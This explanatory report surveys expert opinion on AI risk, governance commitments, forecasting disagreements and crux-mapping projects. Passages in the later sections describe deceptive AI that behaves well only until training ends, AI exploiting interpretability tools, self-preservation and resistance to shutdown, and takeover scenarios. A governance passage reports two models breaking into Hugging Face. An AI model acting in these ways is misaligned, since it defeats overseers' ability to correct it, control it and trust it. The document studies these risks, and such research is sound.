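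The most popular practices fit this criticism. By May 2023, red teaming was already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all three were working on dangerous-capability evaluations, and OpenAI had announced plans for outside audits. But Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that the companies had board risk committees, chief risk officers or internal audit teams. Support for these was lower, though still between 79% and 86%.

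Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, but called the result "a feature, not a bug". They thought it was useful to find out first which practices have broad support, so that companies, standards bodies and regulators can then work out the details. They acknowledged that respondents might have answered more specific statements differently. They also gave no timeframe for companies to act, so some respondents may have had the coming year in mind and others the period just before AGI.

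This defence of the survey is reasonable, but it assumes that the details will be easier to agree on than they probably are. Ninety-two percent of respondents agreed that a company should pause development if it detects "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". One person might apply this to a model that gives a novice slightly better advice on growing a pathogen, and another only to a model that can design a new one unaided. Both would agree with the statement but disagree about almost every actual pause. Only 57% agreed that companies should not deploy models far more capable than any existing ones, which would plainly mean holding back a better product.

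But cost can't explain all the differences. Eighty-eight percent agreed that a company's security should eventually match or exceed that of an intelligence agency, which would be extremely expensive. Respondents seem willing to impose large costs when the benefit is clear to them.

The 2024 survey has a similar weakness by design. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This let respondents judge the measure itself, but it left out the question of who would enforce it. Several respondents objected that effectiveness depended on these conditions. Uuk and colleagues also cautioned that respondents who agreed a measure would reduce a risk didn't necessarily support adopting it, since the survey largely left out costs.

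Experts have been more pessimistic about agreeing on the details. At a workshop held during the 2023 survey, 21 of the invited experts listed obstacles to settling and spreading best practices. They mentioned the lack of criteria for audits and evaluations, the fear that a cautious company would lose out to its rivals, antitrust law, and the danger that a company's own risk reports would be used against it in court. Almost three years later, the terms of an audit were still under discussion, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies.

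Experts may agree even less on what would make it safe to continue. A government can't tell from a list of precautions that every company should take when a company has done enough. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on what the risks are and which methods would best address each one. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority at present, but expects views to converge as the risks become more apparent.

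### What governments and companies have adopted

The EU's AI Act goes further than these surveys by naming an enforcer and a penalty. It requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) that the Commission can evaluate a model before release.

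This power to inspect comes close to the audits that 98% of the 2023 respondents wanted, but it doesn't require an audit of every powerful model. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. Incident reporting also drew criticism that summer. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

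The Paris Call of 9 November 2026, a voluntary declaration by governments and AI companies, covers many of the practices from the surveys. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. The 2023 column below shows the share of experts who thought companies should adopt a practice. The 2024 column shows the share who thought it would be effective, as a range across the four dangers.

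| Practice | 2023 | 2024 | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before release | 98% | 62–87% | Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Reporting safety incidents | 96% | 70–91% | Signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and of exploring a cooperation mechanism |
| Halting work on a dangerous model | 92% | 51–78% | Developers will build shutdown mechanisms, with no stated trigger for using them |
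| Protecting whistleblowers | Not asked | 66–75% | Governments will offer confidential channels |

The promise on shutdown mechanisms is fairly firm and extends to training and to models used only inside a company. The promise on audits is much weaker. Besides the condition in the table, developers need only support evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could cite its current practice as a reason to change nothing. Elsewhere in the declaration, the signatories commit to independent third-party evaluation without that condition, but they tie it to safety standards set or recognised by national authorities and give no date for setting those standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

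The Dutch government listed nine countries and nine companies as signatories. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reproduced a list from the Canadian prime minister's office that had six countries and ten companies. The declaration remained open to others. Of the five companies that Schuett and colleagues had called AGI labs, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were on both lists, and Google and Meta were on neither.

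## How do safety researchers differ from other AI experts and from forecasters?

Most AI researchers do not work on safety, and they see less danger from AI than those who do. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at six leading machine-learning venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%. Before the February 2026 Summit, safety leaders put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 25%.

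The two groups overlap more than you would expect from their medians. Their means, 16% and 34%, are 18 points apart, which is less than the standard deviation within either group (23 and 24 points). A quarter of the authors answered 19% or more, and a quarter of the safety leaders answered 14% or less. If one person were picked at random from each group, the safety leader would quite often be the less worried of the two.

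### What machine-learning authors believe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the third round of a series that began in 2016. Each of the 2,778 respondents saw at most one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| Probability that… | Respondents | Median | Mean | Width of interquartile range |
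|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |
| human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the probability of extinction from loss of control should not be higher than the probability of extinction from AI overall. Yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the samples are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 round produced the same two medians. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely, an effect Sandberg and Bostrom warned about in 2008.

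For another question, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% probability among outcomes for humanity from extremely good to extremely bad. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

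The AI experts surveyed were much less inclined than safety researchers to slow AI down. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. Only 5% chose "much slower", whereas more than 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown. Seventy percent of the experts wanted society to prioritize safety research more, and 54% called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they generally didn't think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

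### Tasks, occupations and dates

The survey also tested the effect of wording. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. This 69-year gap is hard to justify, since an occupation consists of tasks.

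Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap between answers to the two questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who got the question about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have made full automation seem more distant. They may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

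The form of the answer mattered too. Respondents who named the year in which the chance for tasks would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave the probability for fixed years put it 34 years away. Each of these effects is larger than the 14 years between the authors' date for tasks and the safety leaders' median date for AGI, 2033. Comparing two groups' timelines is therefore worth little unless both groups answered the same question in the same form.

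The answers are now three years old, and later publications still rely on them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version of the paper in October 2025 without a newer survey round. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also uses the 2047 date. Machine-learning authors' level of worry may well have changed since the survey, but these figures can't show whether it has.

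### The dispute over the extinction questions

Several AI researchers criticised the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions came from a "doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume machines will outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

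The results weaken part of this criticism. The three questions in the table above don't contain the assumption that Dietterich disliked, and their medians are at least as high as the 5% median for extremely bad outcomes in the question that does. The question about loss of control, which came closest to describing a mechanism as van Erven requested, had the highest median. More detail might have made the survey more informative without making the results less alarming.

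Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the list of venues omitted the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that junior researchers, who get less email, were more likely to reply. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments *against* expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people think. She also thought that at least one survey should measure whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

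That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't make the answers reliable estimates of the danger. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Grace and colleagues themselves cautioned that the respondents were experts in AI, not forecasting, and that the effects of question wording were a reason to doubt the accuracy of even the averages.

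### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the gap. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, one of the six venues, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had based the statements on common objections in 42 interviews with AI researchers. The average ratings for seven of the statements were:

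| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
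| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect AIs to have drives towards self-preservation and to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

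The "tool" and "agent" clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps. Forty-three percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, a "tool" belief, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, an "agent" belief, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think a risk is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

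The groups barely differed on whether AI systems will develop self-preservation drives, but they differed widely on whether people could turn off a misbehaving system. If that pattern is real, many academics and engineers accept that AI systems may resist shutdown, and they disagree with safety researchers mainly about whether the resistance would succeed.

But the evidence on safety researchers is very thin. They made up 9.3% of the sample, which is about ten people, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study. Perhaps only seven of them rated the statements, since every average in their column is consistent with seven ratings.

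Field also asked how well respondents knew various technical terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. In Field's table, 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but elsewhere the paper gives 21% as the share who knew it well or fairly well. Some respondents were also unfamiliar with specialist terms outside safety. Forty-one percent had never heard of Markov random fields, a topic in machine learning, or had only heard of them.

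Respondents who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of respondents who knew this term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

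Worry could just as easily lead to familiarity with these terms, because someone who fears AI has a reason to read about it. Safety researchers learn the terms for their work and are also the most worried, so a handful of them could account for much of a weak correlation, such as the −0.23 between familiarity with "instrumental convergence" and the belief that risks are overstated.

Field ran a small experiment relevant to this explanation. Each respondent read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the data were too weak to show that the warnings had any effect. The experiment doesn't support Field's explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a subject.

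### Superforecasters and the persuasion tournament

Superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts about world events, see even less risk. In 2022 Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated risks to humanity up to 2100. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

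The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a disaster in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 12% among experts and about 2% among superforecasters. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Both extinction figures leave out futures in which people survive but are disempowered, which is one reason they are below the Summit's 25%.

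The two groups disagreed much less about whether AGI would arrive. The tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 75% chance by 2100 and experts 85%, although they were further apart for 2050, at about 21% and 46%. If AI can cause extinction only after AGI arrives, each group's chance of extinction given AGI is roughly

superforecasters: 0.38% / 75% ≈ 0.5%

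experts: 3% / 85% ≈ 3.5%

The experts' figure is still seven times as high. The calculation is rough, because it divides one median by another and only 12 to 15 experts answered the question about AGI. But no plausible correction would make different timelines the main source of the gap. The groups disagreed about what would happen once AGI existed. A 2023 adversarial collaboration between sceptical and worried forecasters examined this dispute more closely.

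### The 2026 panel

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists the experts in the second survey, who included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the early surveys found few differences between experts and superforecasters and no systematic ones between the professions.

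The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Including the experts' 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves their 50% date to the late 2050s, about 25 years after the Summit's 2033.

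Self-selection into safety work is a more likely explanation for such a large gap than differences in definition. The panel's AGI has to outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The Summit's definition set a lower standard of skill but included manual work, so neither is obviously easier to meet.

Superforecasters have moved towards the experts on how large AI's effects will be. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap halved in nine months, during which AI advanced quickly. This question differed from the one in the tournament, but the result suggests that new evidence can bring these groups together,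 even though argument during the tournament did not.

Fifty-eight percent of the panel's experts and 70% of its superforecasters thought AI would have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The institute published no estimate of extinction risk from this survey. It told a reader of *Introducing LEAP* online that it usually studies risk in separate projects, with respondents who know the subject well, but planned to include some risk questions in the panel.

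### Company staff and the public

Anthropic's August 2026 comparison of its staff with US adults shows a similar divide over the pace of progress. Both groups had much the same view of what AI could already do, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), but they disagreed about what it would be able to do by 2030. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while US workers expected 28%.

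Sacher and colleagues also asked how much time AI saves now. Fifty-nine percent of staff reported that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. When they put each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecasts for US economic growth in 2030 were 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to that gap.

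The researchers think the two groups differ in their experience of AI, not in their theories about the economy. That is plausible, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, so the survey has the same problem of cause and effect as Field's. The comparison was also slightly uneven because only the public could answer "don't know", though staff could skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the published percentages exclude them.

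The public may be moving in the same direction as the superforecasters. The share of US adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% in August to 44% in a new sample in September.

### Whose forecasts have been accurate?

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament forecasts that had come due and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. People who saw more long-run risk were not clearly more or less accurate than those who saw less.

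Later results follow the same pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had a stake in the question because he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he found that his own predictions had also been too slow.

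The experts disagreed widely about how soon AI would solve major problems in mathematics. In 2023 the machine-learning authors expected AI to take until 2050 to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In 2025 a quarter of the LEAP experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

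The tendency to underestimate AI progress is a good reason to distrust the late AGI dates of superforecasters and many experts, but a much weaker reason to distrust their risk estimates. If the superforecasters in the tournament had been certain of AGI by 2100, and had kept their view of how dangerous it would be, their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI would have risen from 0.38% to only about 0.5%. To come close to the experts' estimate, they would also have had to see AGI as more dangerous. Faster progress might persuade some of them that it is, because it leaves less time to make AI safe, but the scores don't test that judgement.

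Nobody can score the extinction forecasts directly either, because there is only one world, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts if humanity went extinct. Even with many separate worlds to observe, each with its own AI and its own century, it would take about 86 with no extinctions among them before the evidence favoured an estimate of 0.38% over one of 3% by ten to one.

Superforecasters' skill is real, but they demonstrated it on a different kind of question, mainly geopolitical. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that they stayed accurate on such questions over several years. How far forecasting skill extends is also an open problem for AI systems that make forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. He lists conditional forecasting, or estimating what will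 happen if some other event happens first, among the remaining challenges. The tournament's largest disagreement was over a conditional forecast, the chance of extinction once AGI exists.

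## What do diagrams of the key hypotheses show?

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mostly about what would happen once AGI existed. That question includes many others, such as whether AGI will have its own goals, how fast it will improve and whether its makers will have time to correct their mistakes. A crux map puts each of these disputed questions in its own box and connects the boxes with arrows.

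In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published the map that later projects built on. They thought people had written plenty about the arguments for AI risk, but too little about why someone would favour one argument over another.

### How Cottier and Shah made their map

They began by choosing disputed claims. Looking back, they thought they had picked ideas closely connected to the danger of AI systems working against people, and only those that someone had explained well enough for them to find plausible. They left out claims that seemed uncontroversial within AI safety, such as orthogonality (the idea that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal) and the claim that human values are too complex to sum up in a simple formula.

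These claims are less familiar outside the field. Most respondents to Field's 2025 survey had barely heard of "instrumental convergence", a closely related idea. A map for machine-learning authors would probably need boxes for some of what Cottier and Shah left out.

They then drew the arrows. An arrow means that one claim is evidence for or against another, or bears on it more loosely. It does not mean that one logically implies the other. Some arrows have the label "Yes", "No" or "Defer" and a short reason, and Cottier and Shah warned readers not to follow an arrow blindly if they disagreed with the reason. The map also has boxes for catastrophe scenarios and for approaches to research. Its main hypotheses are:

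| Hypothesis | The question in plain words |
|---|---|
| Agentive AGI | Will the first AGI behave like a single agent pursuing open-ended goals? |
| Incentive for agentive AGI | Do such agents have advantages that make them worth building? |
| Modularity over integration | With equal resources, do many separate AI systems outperform one integrated system? |
| Current research extrapolates to AI services | Will AI develop into a broad collection of superhuman services instead of one general agent? |
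| Incidental agentive AGI | Will agents emerge by accident from something that people or AI systems build? |
| Convergent rationality | Do all sufficiently capable systems end up planning rationally towards an objective? |
| Mesa-optimisation | Will training produce systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal? |
| Discontinuity to AGI | Will capabilities jump suddenly on the way to the first agentive AGI? |
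| Discontinuity from AGI | Will they jump suddenly after it? |
| Recursive self-improvement | Is one system improving itself more likely than automated AI research spread over many systems? |
| Machine learning scales to AGI | Can existing techniques reach human level without fundamental changes? |
| Deep insights needed | Does aligned AI require a much deeper understanding of intelligence? |
| Broad basin for corrigibility | Will an AI that tries to help its overseer tend to correct its own remaining faults? |
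| Inconspicuous failure | Will a catastrophic failure be extremely hard to anticipate or recognise? |
| Creeping failure | Could small problems build up to a catastrophe as AI gradually gains influence? |

### From a hypothesis to a research agenda

Suppose a researcher answers "yes" to the first question and expects AGI to be a goal-directed agent. If people block one harmful plan, such an agent may find the most similar one they forgot to block, and it may have reason to hide its actions. This makes an inconspicuous failure more likely. The researcher will want something close to a mathematical proof that a system is aligned before anyone switches it on. If they also think that nobody understands intelligence well enough to supply such a proof, they will favour foundational research over experiments on existing models.

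A researcher who answers "no" may expect what Eric Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a particular job. Failures should then be easier to see, and people can rely more on feedback to correct course.

But two people who say "no" to the first question may disagree on later ones. One may think that companies will build agents later because agents are more efficient, or that agents will emerge by accident during training. That person can be as worried as someone who said "yes". The "Defer" label covers people who think nobody has defined agency clearly enough to answer. A survey that collected only probabilities might record them at 50%, alongside people who understand the question but are unsure of the answer.

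The map also links disputes that look separate. Advocates of corrigible AI, which tries to help its overseer and accepts correction, disagree about how much theory they need first. Some would run experiments and fix errors as they appear, while others want a new mathematical theory of preferences. The experimental approach needs plenty of time for trial and error, so it depends on capabilities not jumping suddenly. People who disagree about research methods may therefore be disagreeing about the speed of progress.

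This may help explain why the experts in the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues were so divided over AI designs that could be proved safe. Proofs are far more useful to someone who expects a single, hidden failure than to someone who expects many visible ones. O'Brien and colleagues did not ask for reasons, though, so this is only a guess.

### What the map leaves out

Cottier and Shah acknowledged that the map covers only part of the debate and does not list every reason for or against an idea. They chose its scope partly out of personal interest. The map omits timelines, misuse, and the possibility that AI makes other dangers, such as nuclear war, more likely.

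One reader pointed out a more awkward omission: the map has no box for whether AI developers will be careful without outside pressure. Many disagreements about AI risk depend on this question, and it affects how much anyone can rely on correcting course later. Shah himself had suggested that developers would fix safety problems properly, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. The reader thought many people at MIRI expected developers to patch over problems instead. One of the mapmakers agreed that the question was a real crux.

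Other readers noticed missing arrows. No arrow connected AI services to correcting course through feedback, for example, although better tools should presumably help. One of the mapmakers said another possible arrow was too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow may mean that two claims are unrelated, that their connection is weak or that nobody thought of it. When someone questioned an arrow that was included, from agentive AGI to a scenario in which AI outcompetes humans economically, the same mapmaker was no longer certain why it was there.

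### From a drawing to a model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to extend the map and make it quantitative. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led it, and Cottier was on the team. The project began publishing a series of eight online posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, in August 2021 and released a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, in June 2022.

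The team divided the debate into linked modules, each with its own diagram:

- **Analogies and priors** uses evidence from evolution, the human brain, human history and past AI research to estimate how hard it is to improve intelligence.
- **Paths to high-level machine intelligence** covers the ways people might build machines that can do almost all economically relevant information-processing work, or quickly learn to.
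- **Takeoff** covers how fast capabilities would grow after that, and whether they would jump.
- **Learned optimisation** covers systems whose goals differ from the one their developers trained them on.
- **Safety agendas** estimates how various kinds of research would change the risk.
- **Failure modes** collects the results and divides catastrophes into takeovers by one project or coalition and a gradual or sudden loss of control to many AI systems.

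In the MTAIR model, an arrow means that information about one claim changes the probability of another. For example, the analogies module uses a naive Bayes classifier to update the odds that intelligence is easy to improve. For each piece of evidence, it multiplies those odds by how likely the evidence is if improvement is easy, divided by how likely it is if improvement is hard.

Suppose two people both think there is a 50% chance that improvement is easy, and both accept that human intelligence evolved very quickly. The first thinks this speed is three times as likely if improvement is easy as if it is hard, so their odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. The second thinks it equally likely either way and stays at 50%. They disagree only about the biology's relevance to AI. The rule treats pieces of evidence as independent, so if two facts about the brain are both signs of the same simple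 design, it counts that design twice.

Because the model's modules are linked, a disagreement about takeoff speed can become a disagreement about whether one AI project could take over at all. One route to a takeover in the model is for a project to outgrow the rest of the world economy. A project that starts with 1% of world output, while the rest of the world stands still, needs just under seven doublings to reach half. If it doubles monthly, a year's lead over its rivals is more than enough, but if it doubles yearly, a year's lead gives it only one doubling.

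### One module, node by node

*Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization* explains the module on learned goals with the example of a program trained to get through mazes in which every door, including the exit, is red. The program may learn to search for red doors instead of exits. Both goals produce the same behaviour in training, but in a maze with a blue exit, a program that learned to search for red doors will skilfully find its way to one of those instead.

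In the model, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fails in this way if four things are all true.

**It contains a learned optimiser.** This means that training has produced a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. The first node covers whether people will build HLMI through a training process, such as deep learning, rather than by a method like copying a human brain into software. The second covers the theoretical argument, which depends on whether search generalises better than a collection of finely tuned skills, whether the training task is broad (such as predicting the next word in a huge collection of text), and what kinds of solution the training process tends to find. The third adds analogies with existing AI, with firms in an economy, and with humans, whom natural selection shaped for reproduction but who pursue many other things.

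**The AI's goal matches the intended one only in training.** Few people dispute this step. Many more goals would lead to good performance on the training data than would still be right in new situations.

**The mismatch is dangerous.** This claim depends on three nodes. The first is the broad basin for corrigibility from the 2019 map, since a helpful system might correct its own faults in time. The second is how harmful accidental goals tend to be, because some may be merely odd. The third is whether the system is deceptive. The team compares the system to an employee on a trial period. One employee works hard because they value hard work. Another wants to do whatever the company wants and tries to find out what that is. A deceptive employee works hard only until the job is secure.

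The model then compares deceptive systems with those that try to find out what their developers want. Almost any goal could give a system a reason to deceive, while honest helpfulness requires an accurate idea of what the developers want. But a deceptive system must care about what happens after training and work out that it is being trained. The team was very uncertain which kind training would be more likely to produce, and which would survive further training.

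**People fail to stop its deployment** if they do not recognise the danger or cannot coordinate to act on it. Deception makes the danger harder to recognise, and transparency research should make it easier. But the team allowed for the possibility that transparency tools could make matters worse, because a deceptive system might exploit the tools' weaknesses.

This structure helps make sense of CaML's 2026 poll on whether interpretability tools will catch deceptive models. The panellist who thought the answer depended on training pressure was partly addressing the third step, how deception arises and survives. The panellist who predicted an arms race was addressing the fourth step, but the poll combined both answers into one score.

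The module's main weakness is that it mostly follows one paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The team read alternative views but did not build them into the model. A reader who rejects the paper's central concept can give the first step a low probability but cannot use the module to show what they think will happen instead.

### What became of the numbers

The team built the model in Analytica, a commercial program that lets users enter probabilities and trace their effects. Anyone could view a small model with the free version, but editing the full one required an expensive licence. The team shared the model privately. The 2022 report describes the software as an "initial" implementation that can take in probability estimates, which does not mean that it contains estimates by experts.

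The team had planned to get these from experts, but first wanted to check that experts meant the same things by the same words. It designed a card-sorting exercise in which people group terms from AI safety and explain their choices aloud. By the time of the last post, the team had tried the exercise only on its own members and had found no way to summarise the results except through long discussion.

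*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 thesis by Valentin Jakob Meyer, conflicts with this, reporting that the project gathered probabilities partly through structured expert interviews. The team's own description is more reliable on this point, and there is no sign that the team later published outside experts' estimates. The 2022 report seems to have been the project's last major product.

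One likely reason is the amount of work. A yes-or-no claim that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of answers, and a claim that depends on six needs 64. Modellers can reduce the number by assuming, for example, that safety research always cuts a risk by the same fraction, but that assumption might itself be a crux. Meyer's chapter estimates that turning one argument into a model took 200 to 400 hours of expert time.

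*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) therefore proposed giving the work to language models. Meyer's system, AMTAIR, extracts claims and causal links from a text, then adds probabilities. It reduced weeks of work to minutes, although Meyer called the extraction imperfect and its validation preliminary. AMTAIR's *Research Proposal* sought about $200,000 to develop the tools over a year. Others have used language models to extract reasoning from spoken debates, as in *Why They Disagree* (2025).

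The software can produce a model in minutes, but someone still has to check it. *The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to Meyer's thesis, concedes that experts can disagree about an argument's basic structure, so there is no single correct map to compare with the software's. Someone also has to look for simple mistakes. Meyer's chapter lists six probabilities from an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and gives their product as 5%, but the listed numbers multiply to 6.4%. That mistake is in the chapter's text and may have nothing to do with the software.

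### Sorting catastrophes instead of cruxes

In 2022, Zachary Kenton, Rohin Shah and others on the AGI safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, drew a much simpler diagram. They reviewed well-known accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe and sorted them by technical cause and by path to harm.

They distinguished two causes. In specification gaming, developers reward the wrong behaviour during training. In goal misgeneralisation, the rewards are right but the system learns a goal that makes it behave wrongly in new situations, as the maze program did. Catastrophe results either from a misaligned system that seeks power or from many systems interacting.

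| | 2019 map | MTAIR | DeepMind classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Disputed claims, scenarios and research approaches | The same, grouped into modules | Technical causes and paths to harm |
| Meaning of an arrow | One claim bears on another | One claim changes another's probability | A published account links a cause to a path |
| Numbers | None | Places for probabilities | None |

The team concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their arguments suggest, because many accounts give similar reasons for the danger. Several accounts in *Threat Model Literature Review*, including Carlsmith's argument and Christiano's story of influence-seeking systems, combine both technical causes and lead to power-seeking AI. This is consistent with the 2020 survey, in which researchers divided their probability very differently among five scenarios, because people can agree about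 what could go wrong in training and still disagree about what would follow. The review concentrated on popular accounts with a technical source of risk, so it left out many of the people who worry most about war or misuse.

The categories are less clear than the diagram suggests. DeepMind's team counted feedback as good only if it rewarded exactly what a competent, well-meaning AI would do. The team noted that, by this standard, one wrongly rewarded example among a huge number makes a failure count as specification gaming. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* objected that the technical causes needed finer distinctions. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah instead divides the subject into a model of how people will build AGI and a model of how it would then cause a catastrophe. Shah argues that the field still lacks compelling examples.

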